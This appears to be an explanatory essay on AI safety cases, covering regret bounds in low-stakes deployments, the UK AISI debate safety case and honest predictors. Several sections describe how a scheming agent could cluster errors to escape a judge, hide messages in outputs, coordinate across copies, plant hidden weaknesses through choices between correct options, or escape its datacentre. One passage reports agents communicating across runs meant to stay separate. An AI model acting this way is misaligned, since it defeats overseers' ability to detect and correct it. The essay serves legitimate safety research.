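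Their forecasts also assume that deployment prompts come from the same distribution as test prompts. They suggest using records of past use and updating the forecast during deployment, which would help with gradual changes. But if a trigger depended on a future date, neither the records nor the updates would show it until it was too late. Importance sampling might reveal the trigger if the evaluator thought to include the date in the prompt. Of these approaches, only estimation from the weights might find it without such a guess, provided the broad distribution of inputs included the date.

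Like ordinary tests, all these methods need a judge that can recognise the harm in a single output, and false alarms matter more when the estimates are tiny. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 100,000, an estimated failure rate of one in 100,000 could be entirely due to false alarms. Angell and colleagues warn that a sufficiently capable misaligned model could cause harm that its judge does not detect. Estimating from the weights requires a precise mathematical definition of the harm, although Wu and Hilton point out that the definition could rely on another model's verdict. For example, "writes buggy code" could mean that GPT-4 answers yes when asked whether the code contains bugs.

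No judge of single outputs can detect harm that arises only from many outputs together or from how the world responds to them. Advice to sell a company's shares may be reasonable for one investor but could cause a crash if a million investors receive it on the same morning. Even a very precise estimate of the probability that a model gives this advice would not reveal the danger, because the judge would score every copy as harmless.

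## Can a deployment be arranged so that only average behaviour matters?

A rare catastrophe is hard to rule out because a single decision can cause it. A developer who can't measure that risk can use the system only where a few decisions can't do much harm. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano described this *low-stakes setting* in 2021. Only average behaviour matters there, and sampling works best for measuring averages.

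### Many small decisions

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, state Christiano's definition in terms of three quantities:

- ρ is the most that any single decision can cost;
- k is the number of decisions the system makes before its developers can retrain it on the results;
- T is the total number of decisions.

The aim is to do almost as well as an aligned system, meaning one that does what its developers intend. The total shortfall over T decisions, called *regret* in learning theory, should be at most of the order of ρk√T. The average regret per decision is then at most of the order of ρk/√T, which approaches zero as T grows.

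Suppose a decision can cost at most $100 and the developers retrain after every k = 1,000 decisions. Ignoring constant factors, the average regret is at most $10 per decision after 100 million decisions and $1 after 10 billion. For the first million decisions (k²), the bound is no better than assuming that every decision costs the full $100.

Unlike an ordinary test, this approach doesn't require future inputs to resemble past ones. When the inputs change, the system may make bad decisions for a while, but the developers retrain it on the new cases before the damage becomes large. This works only if the system can't quickly corrupt its own training or take control away from people.

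In the argument for the bound, each decision's score is the expected loss from making it instead of an aligned decision, assuming that the system behaves in an aligned way from then on. Suppose three aligned decisions would lead to an outcome worth 100. Replacing the first with the system's actual decision lowers the value to 97, replacing the second as well leaves it at 97, and replacing all three lowers it to 92. The scores are 3, 0 and 5, which add up to the total regret of 8. The scores add up to the total regret for any number of decisions, even if the decisions affect one another. However, each score has to include all the later consequences of a decision, which nobody can calculate exactly. Christiano therefore settles for doing as well as an aligned system in expectation, given what is known at the time.

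The next step uses gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a model in the direction that reduces its loss. A standard theorem limits the regret to the order of √T if the loss is convex, meaning roughly that it is shaped like a bowl, with no separate valleys to get stuck in. The loss of a neural network isn't convex, so the theorem doesn't apply. Christiano replies that the fair comparison is with the best model that training can find, since imperfect training also limits how good an aligned system could be. He adds that any satisfactory alignment method must make the aligned model about as easy to find as an unaligned one. This argument is plausible, but it doesn't prove the bound for neural networks, where it remains a goal.

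### When once is too often

Christiano described the opposite case in *Learning with catastrophes* (2016). It defines a catastrophe as an event so bad that it must not happen even once, such as a self-driving car speeding up in a residential area and hitting a pedestrian. It measures a system's performance by two numbers, the probability that it causes a catastrophe and its total reward if it causes none, so a good average can't make up for a single catastrophe.

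The post assumes that during training a judge can label any record of observations and actions, including invented ones, as catastrophic or not. The system can then learn to avoid catastrophes that have never happened. Developers could in principle search all possible situations for catastrophes and train the system on each one they find, but the number of situations grows exponentially. A more practical method is for a second AI system to invent situations in which the first one fails. Even if the second system finds no failures after many attempts, that doesn't limit the risk in situations it would never invent. The post describes this method as unlikely to be enough on its own.

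The post also assumes that some way of behaving is never catastrophic, whatever the environment does. A commenter objected that no behaviour can meet this condition if the judge looks only at outcomes, because an environment could produce a terrible outcome no matter what the system does. The judge therefore has to assess whether the system made a terrible decision in a plausible situation, which is part of the post's informal definition.

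*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* applied this kind of training to a classifier that filters a language model's outputs. The training doubled the time that human testers needed to find a failure, from 13 to 26 minutes with a software tool and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. A determined attacker would still need less than an hour.

Christiano later required a model to behave *acceptably* in every case and to earn a high reward on average. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* explains that an honest mistake counts as acceptable. Developers would then need a worst-case guarantee only against unacceptable behaviour, such as deception, and could judge everything else by its average.

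### From an error rate to a safety case

Buhl and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), apply the low-stakes idea to an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The agent works in a datacentre with no outside connection. Developers send it a question, it works for a fixed period such as 12 hours and returns a paper, and they then reset the datacentre. The main danger is that the agent sabotages the research, for example by faking results. Its training consists of debates between two AI systems, which a judge decides. The safety case makes four claims:

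1. Training has taught the agent to debate nearly as well as possible.
2. An agent that debates this well is wrong in at most a share ε′ of cases.
3. With continued training during deployment, its error rate stays below a slightly higher limit, ε.
4. With an error rate of ε, the agent cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

The first three claims would establish an average, but none is secure yet. The first fails if the agent deliberately avoids strategies that training would reinforce, and Buhl and colleagues don't know how to rule this out. A commenter on UK AISI's forum version of the sketch argued that solving this problem completely might be almost as hard as solving alignment.

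Because the agent is sometimes wrong even after training, the regret bound becomes

ρk√T + ρε′T

again ignoring constant factors. The second term grows in proportion to T, so the average regret no longer approaches zero. With a maximum cost of $100 per decision and an ε′ of 0.1%, the second term adds 10 cents per decision, however long the system runs.

The fourth claim links this average to disasters. If each decision can cause a loss of at most ρ, a disaster with a total loss of D takes at least D/ρ bad decisions, leaving aside bad luck. With a maximum loss of $100 per decision, losing $1 million takes at least 10,000 bad decisions. Buhl and colleagues use Z for the smallest number of bad actions that can cause an unacceptable outcome, and argue that the agent cannot take Z bad actions in one episode.

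### Ten errors on average, fifty for a disaster

Suppose an episode has 10,000 actions, ε is 0.1% and Z is 50. The agent then makes ten errors per episode on average, a fifth of the number needed for a disaster. The table shows how the risk depends on where the errors fall, with the average at ten in every row.

| How the errors fall | Chance of at least 50 in an episode |
|---|---|
| Independently, at the same rate everywhere | 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁹ |
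| At ten times the usual rate in one episode in 1,000, because the topic is hard | about 0.1% |
| Exactly 50 in one episode in five, and none in the others | 20% |

By Markov's inequality, the chance of at least Z errors among n actions is at most nε/Z, which here is 10/50, or 20%. The last row reaches this limit, so nobody can prove a lower one from the average alone. For Z = 1 the formula gives the union bound. If a disaster takes 50 bad actions instead of one, the limit falls only by a factor of 50. For the limit to be one in a million, the error rate would have to be one error per 200 million actions.

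The relevant figure is 20%, because the safety case has to cover an agent that schemes to do harm exactly when the judge won't notice. Such an agent has no reason to scatter its errors at random. It could make no errors in four episodes and 50 in the fifth, and its average error rate would still be 0.1%. The first row would be right for an agent whose errors were unrelated accidents.

Buhl and colleagues can't tell where the judge fails, so they assume that every error does as much harm as possible. It would be inconsistent to combine this caution with the assumption that errors are independent. They propose calculating the number of bad actions from a probability distribution over ε and call this step straightforward, but that is true only if the distribution describes how much the error rate varies from episode to episode.

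If the error rate were at most 0.1% in *every* episode, no episode could contain more than ten errors, and the disaster would be impossible. An evaluator could also test whole episodes and count each one with 50 or more bad actions as a failure. But the evaluator would have to recognise the bad actions, including those the judge overlooked.

### An average that holds for any sequence

One statistical method controls an error rate even if an opponent chooses the data. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, developed it for predictions that come with a range, such as tomorrow's volatility of a share price. The range should miss the true value in a chosen share α of cases, say 10%. The method sets the width of the range with a dial αₜ, where a higher setting makes the range narrower. After each prediction, it moves the dial:

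αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

Here errₜ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. With γ = 0.005, each miss lowers the dial by 0.0045 and each success raises it by 0.0005. If the dial falls below 0, the range includes every possible value, so the next prediction cannot miss. If it rises above 1, the range is empty and the next prediction must miss. The dial therefore never moves far outside the interval from 0 to 1, which means that misses and successes have to balance. After T predictions, the share of misses differs from α by at most

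(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT)

If the dial starts at 0.1, the share of misses after T predictions is within 181/T of 0.1, so it is within one percentage point of 10% after 18,100 predictions. This holds for any sequence of data, even if the examples are dependent or their distribution changes.

Gibbs and Candès examined 12 stocks and show four for which a method with a fixed setting clearly failed, including Fannie Mae, a mortgage company, during the 2008 financial crisis. With the adaptive method, the miss rate over two-year periods varied no more than it would have if misses had been independent.

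The guarantee barely constrains when the misses occur. A run of 1,800 successes would raise the dial from 0.1 to 1, and about 220 misses in a row could then follow before the range included everything. A larger step size shortens the longest possible run of misses but makes the width of the range less stable. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) derives limits for shorter periods without knowing in advance how quickly the data change, but turning those limits into a miss rate requires a smooth enough distribution. Unlike share prices, which don't respond to the position of the dial, a scheming agent might wait until the dial was high before misbehaving.

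The same rule could control how lenient a gate is towards an agent's actions, counting an error each time a harmful action gets through. With a target error rate of 0.1%, a dial that starts each episode at 0.001 and the same step size, one early error would make the gate block about the next 800 actions. An episode of 10,000 actions could contain at most 11 errors, whatever order the agent tried the actions in, so the gate would prevent any disaster that requires 50 harmful actions to get through in one episode.

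But the rule relies on a judge to determine after each action whether it was harmful. If the judge misses an act of sabotage, the rule counts it as a success and makes the gate more lenient. Adaptive conformal inference can therefore limit the strategic placement of errors only if those errors are detected.

### How a low-stakes deployment can fail

Whether a deployment is low-stakes depends on its surroundings, so the argument fails if the agent can change them. An agent needs to succeed only once at escaping the datacentre or disabling its own retraining, and the developers may be unable to reverse it. In the comments on UK AISI's post, one reader expected an agent to persuade people to let it out. One of the sketch's authors agreed that the low-stakes claim is the weakest part, and that the sketch doesn't stress enough that the precautions may not hold. But the author was more optimistic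 that, at least for a time, other controls could handle these problems well enough for debate to help catch subtler sabotage.

The calculation with Z also requires episodes to be isolated from one another. If each episode contains ten errors and they can build on one another, five episodes are enough for a disaster that takes 50 errors. Resetting the datacentre is meant to prevent this, but the agent might interfere with the reset or hide messages in its papers. Copies of one model might also coordinate without communicating, because they reason alike and could arrive at the same plan. According to *Who Can Say No?* (2026), AI agents at OpenAI did communicate between May and July 2026 across runs that were meant to stay separate. UK AISI lists as an open research question how to ensure that the errors left after training aren't correlated in ways that could be used against people's intentions.

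Harm can also build up from actions that the judge is right to accept. Christiano gives the example of a world with so many safeguards that any big change has to happen in tiny pieces over thousands of days. AI could still do great damage there if people didn't understand the pieces. Humans might slowly lose influence over institutions in this way.

An agent that writes code often chooses between equally good solutions. Suppose it makes 100 choices between two correct options, and the program has a hidden weakness only if it picks a particular option every time. Random choices would produce the weakness with a probability of about 10⁻³⁰. An agent that wanted the weakness could produce it every time, and its error rate would still be zero because both options are correct. Buhl and colleagues hope to prevent this with *unexploitable search*, which would make the agent choose among good solutions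 in a way that leaves it no room to pursue a hidden aim. Rewarding randomness in general isn't enough, because the agent could vary harmless details, such as variable names, and keep control of the choices that matter.

*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) raises a similar problem for debate. A debater can be honest and follow all the rules of the task while using the transcript to disclose information it shouldn't. Limiting the rate of false answers doesn't prevent such disclosures.

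Z can also change during deployment, because continued training may make the agent capable of sabotaging research with fewer bad actions. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases for justifying a system after it has been developed, whereas established safety engineering uses a safety case to reduce hazards throughout a system's life. A restricted datacentre reduces hazards by design, but developers would have to estimate Z again as the agent improves. They can only do this by reasoning about what the agent could do, because a sample of its past actions doesn't reveal the most efficient sabotage.

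### Extending the argument to high stakes

Buhl and colleagues think the low-stakes claim probably won't hold for the most dangerous superhuman systems. They still see a use for it, because an early system under careful restrictions might do the alignment research that later systems need.

They also have two tentative ideas for high-stakes use. One is to apply the continued training to candidate actions before the agent takes any of them. Generating many candidates might then reduce the expected loss further. They think this could keep the error rate stable, but not show that the remaining errors are harmless.

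The other is that the evidence for the first two claims may support more than an average. For example, a method that finds situations in which an agent would behave badly could also help developers train it on realistic versions of them. People may also be less likely to overlook serious errors than trivial ones, in which case the remaining errors would do little harm. This is plausible for accidents, but a scheming agent would look for serious errors that people overlook. Buhl and colleagues are far from confident in either idea. Irving, the last author of the sketch, has since announced a $160 million grant for Resolution, an organisation that will look for ways to become more confident in alignment, or for evidence of the obstacles to doing so.

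### Would training produce a system that coordinates its errors?

The 20% risk assumes an agent that places its errors strategically. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* that a suitable training method is very unlikely to produce such an agent. Their system only estimates probabilities, including the probability that an action will cause harm, and a gate blocks actions based on these estimates. To cause a disaster, the predictor would have to underestimate the danger many times in a coordinated way.

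The training method compares the predictor's answers with the probabilities that a fixed dataset supports, and never rewards the predictor for what happens after someone uses an answer. Training therefore gives the predictor no direct reason to coordinate its errors towards an outcome, although it could still accidentally favour one that does.

The main theorem sorts all possible predictors into bands with a similar total error. It then states that

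P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C · R

where R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, and C limits how much training can increase that share. If R is one in a trillion and C is 1,000, the probability is at most one in a billion. The proof takes only a few lines, because the assumptions about C and R do nearly all the work. Nobody can calculate either number in practice. Bengio and colleagues suggest searching for dangerous predictors, but say that such a search can only refute a claim that R is small, not certify it.

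Bengio and colleagues illustrate why R should be small with a chatbot that slowly damages the mental health of 100 users. Suppose this requires the gate to make errors on 100 messages to each user, and that 1% of predictors make any given error. If the errors were independent, only a share of 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ of predictors would make all 10,000. Bengio and colleagues stress that independence is only a heuristic here and that the theorem doesn't assume it. Correlation between errors matters as much here as it did for the research agent. If a single flaw in predicting emotional dependence caused all 10,000 errors, and 1% of predictors had that flaw, the share would be 1%.

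The theorem covers dangers that arise within the predictor, not harm from uncoordinated mistakes caused by too little data or computation. It also measures danger by what the data support, so it doesn't protect against hazards that the data don't reveal. Many actions that each pass the gate could also add up to an unacceptable risk. Bengio and colleagues therefore add a separate condition on the whole deployment, which developers have to check or assume. They suggest dividing a total risk budget among the individual answers, but this requires a proven rule for how the risks combine.

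Bengio and colleagues' proposal also conflicts with the low-stakes approach. Christiano's bound and the third claim of the debate safety case both depend on retraining the system on its own decisions during deployment. Bengio and colleagues forbid this feedback because it could teach a predictor to influence the world. They allow events after deployment to be used only as ordinary data for a later training run, so their method cannot rely on continual retraining to correct the predictor's errors.
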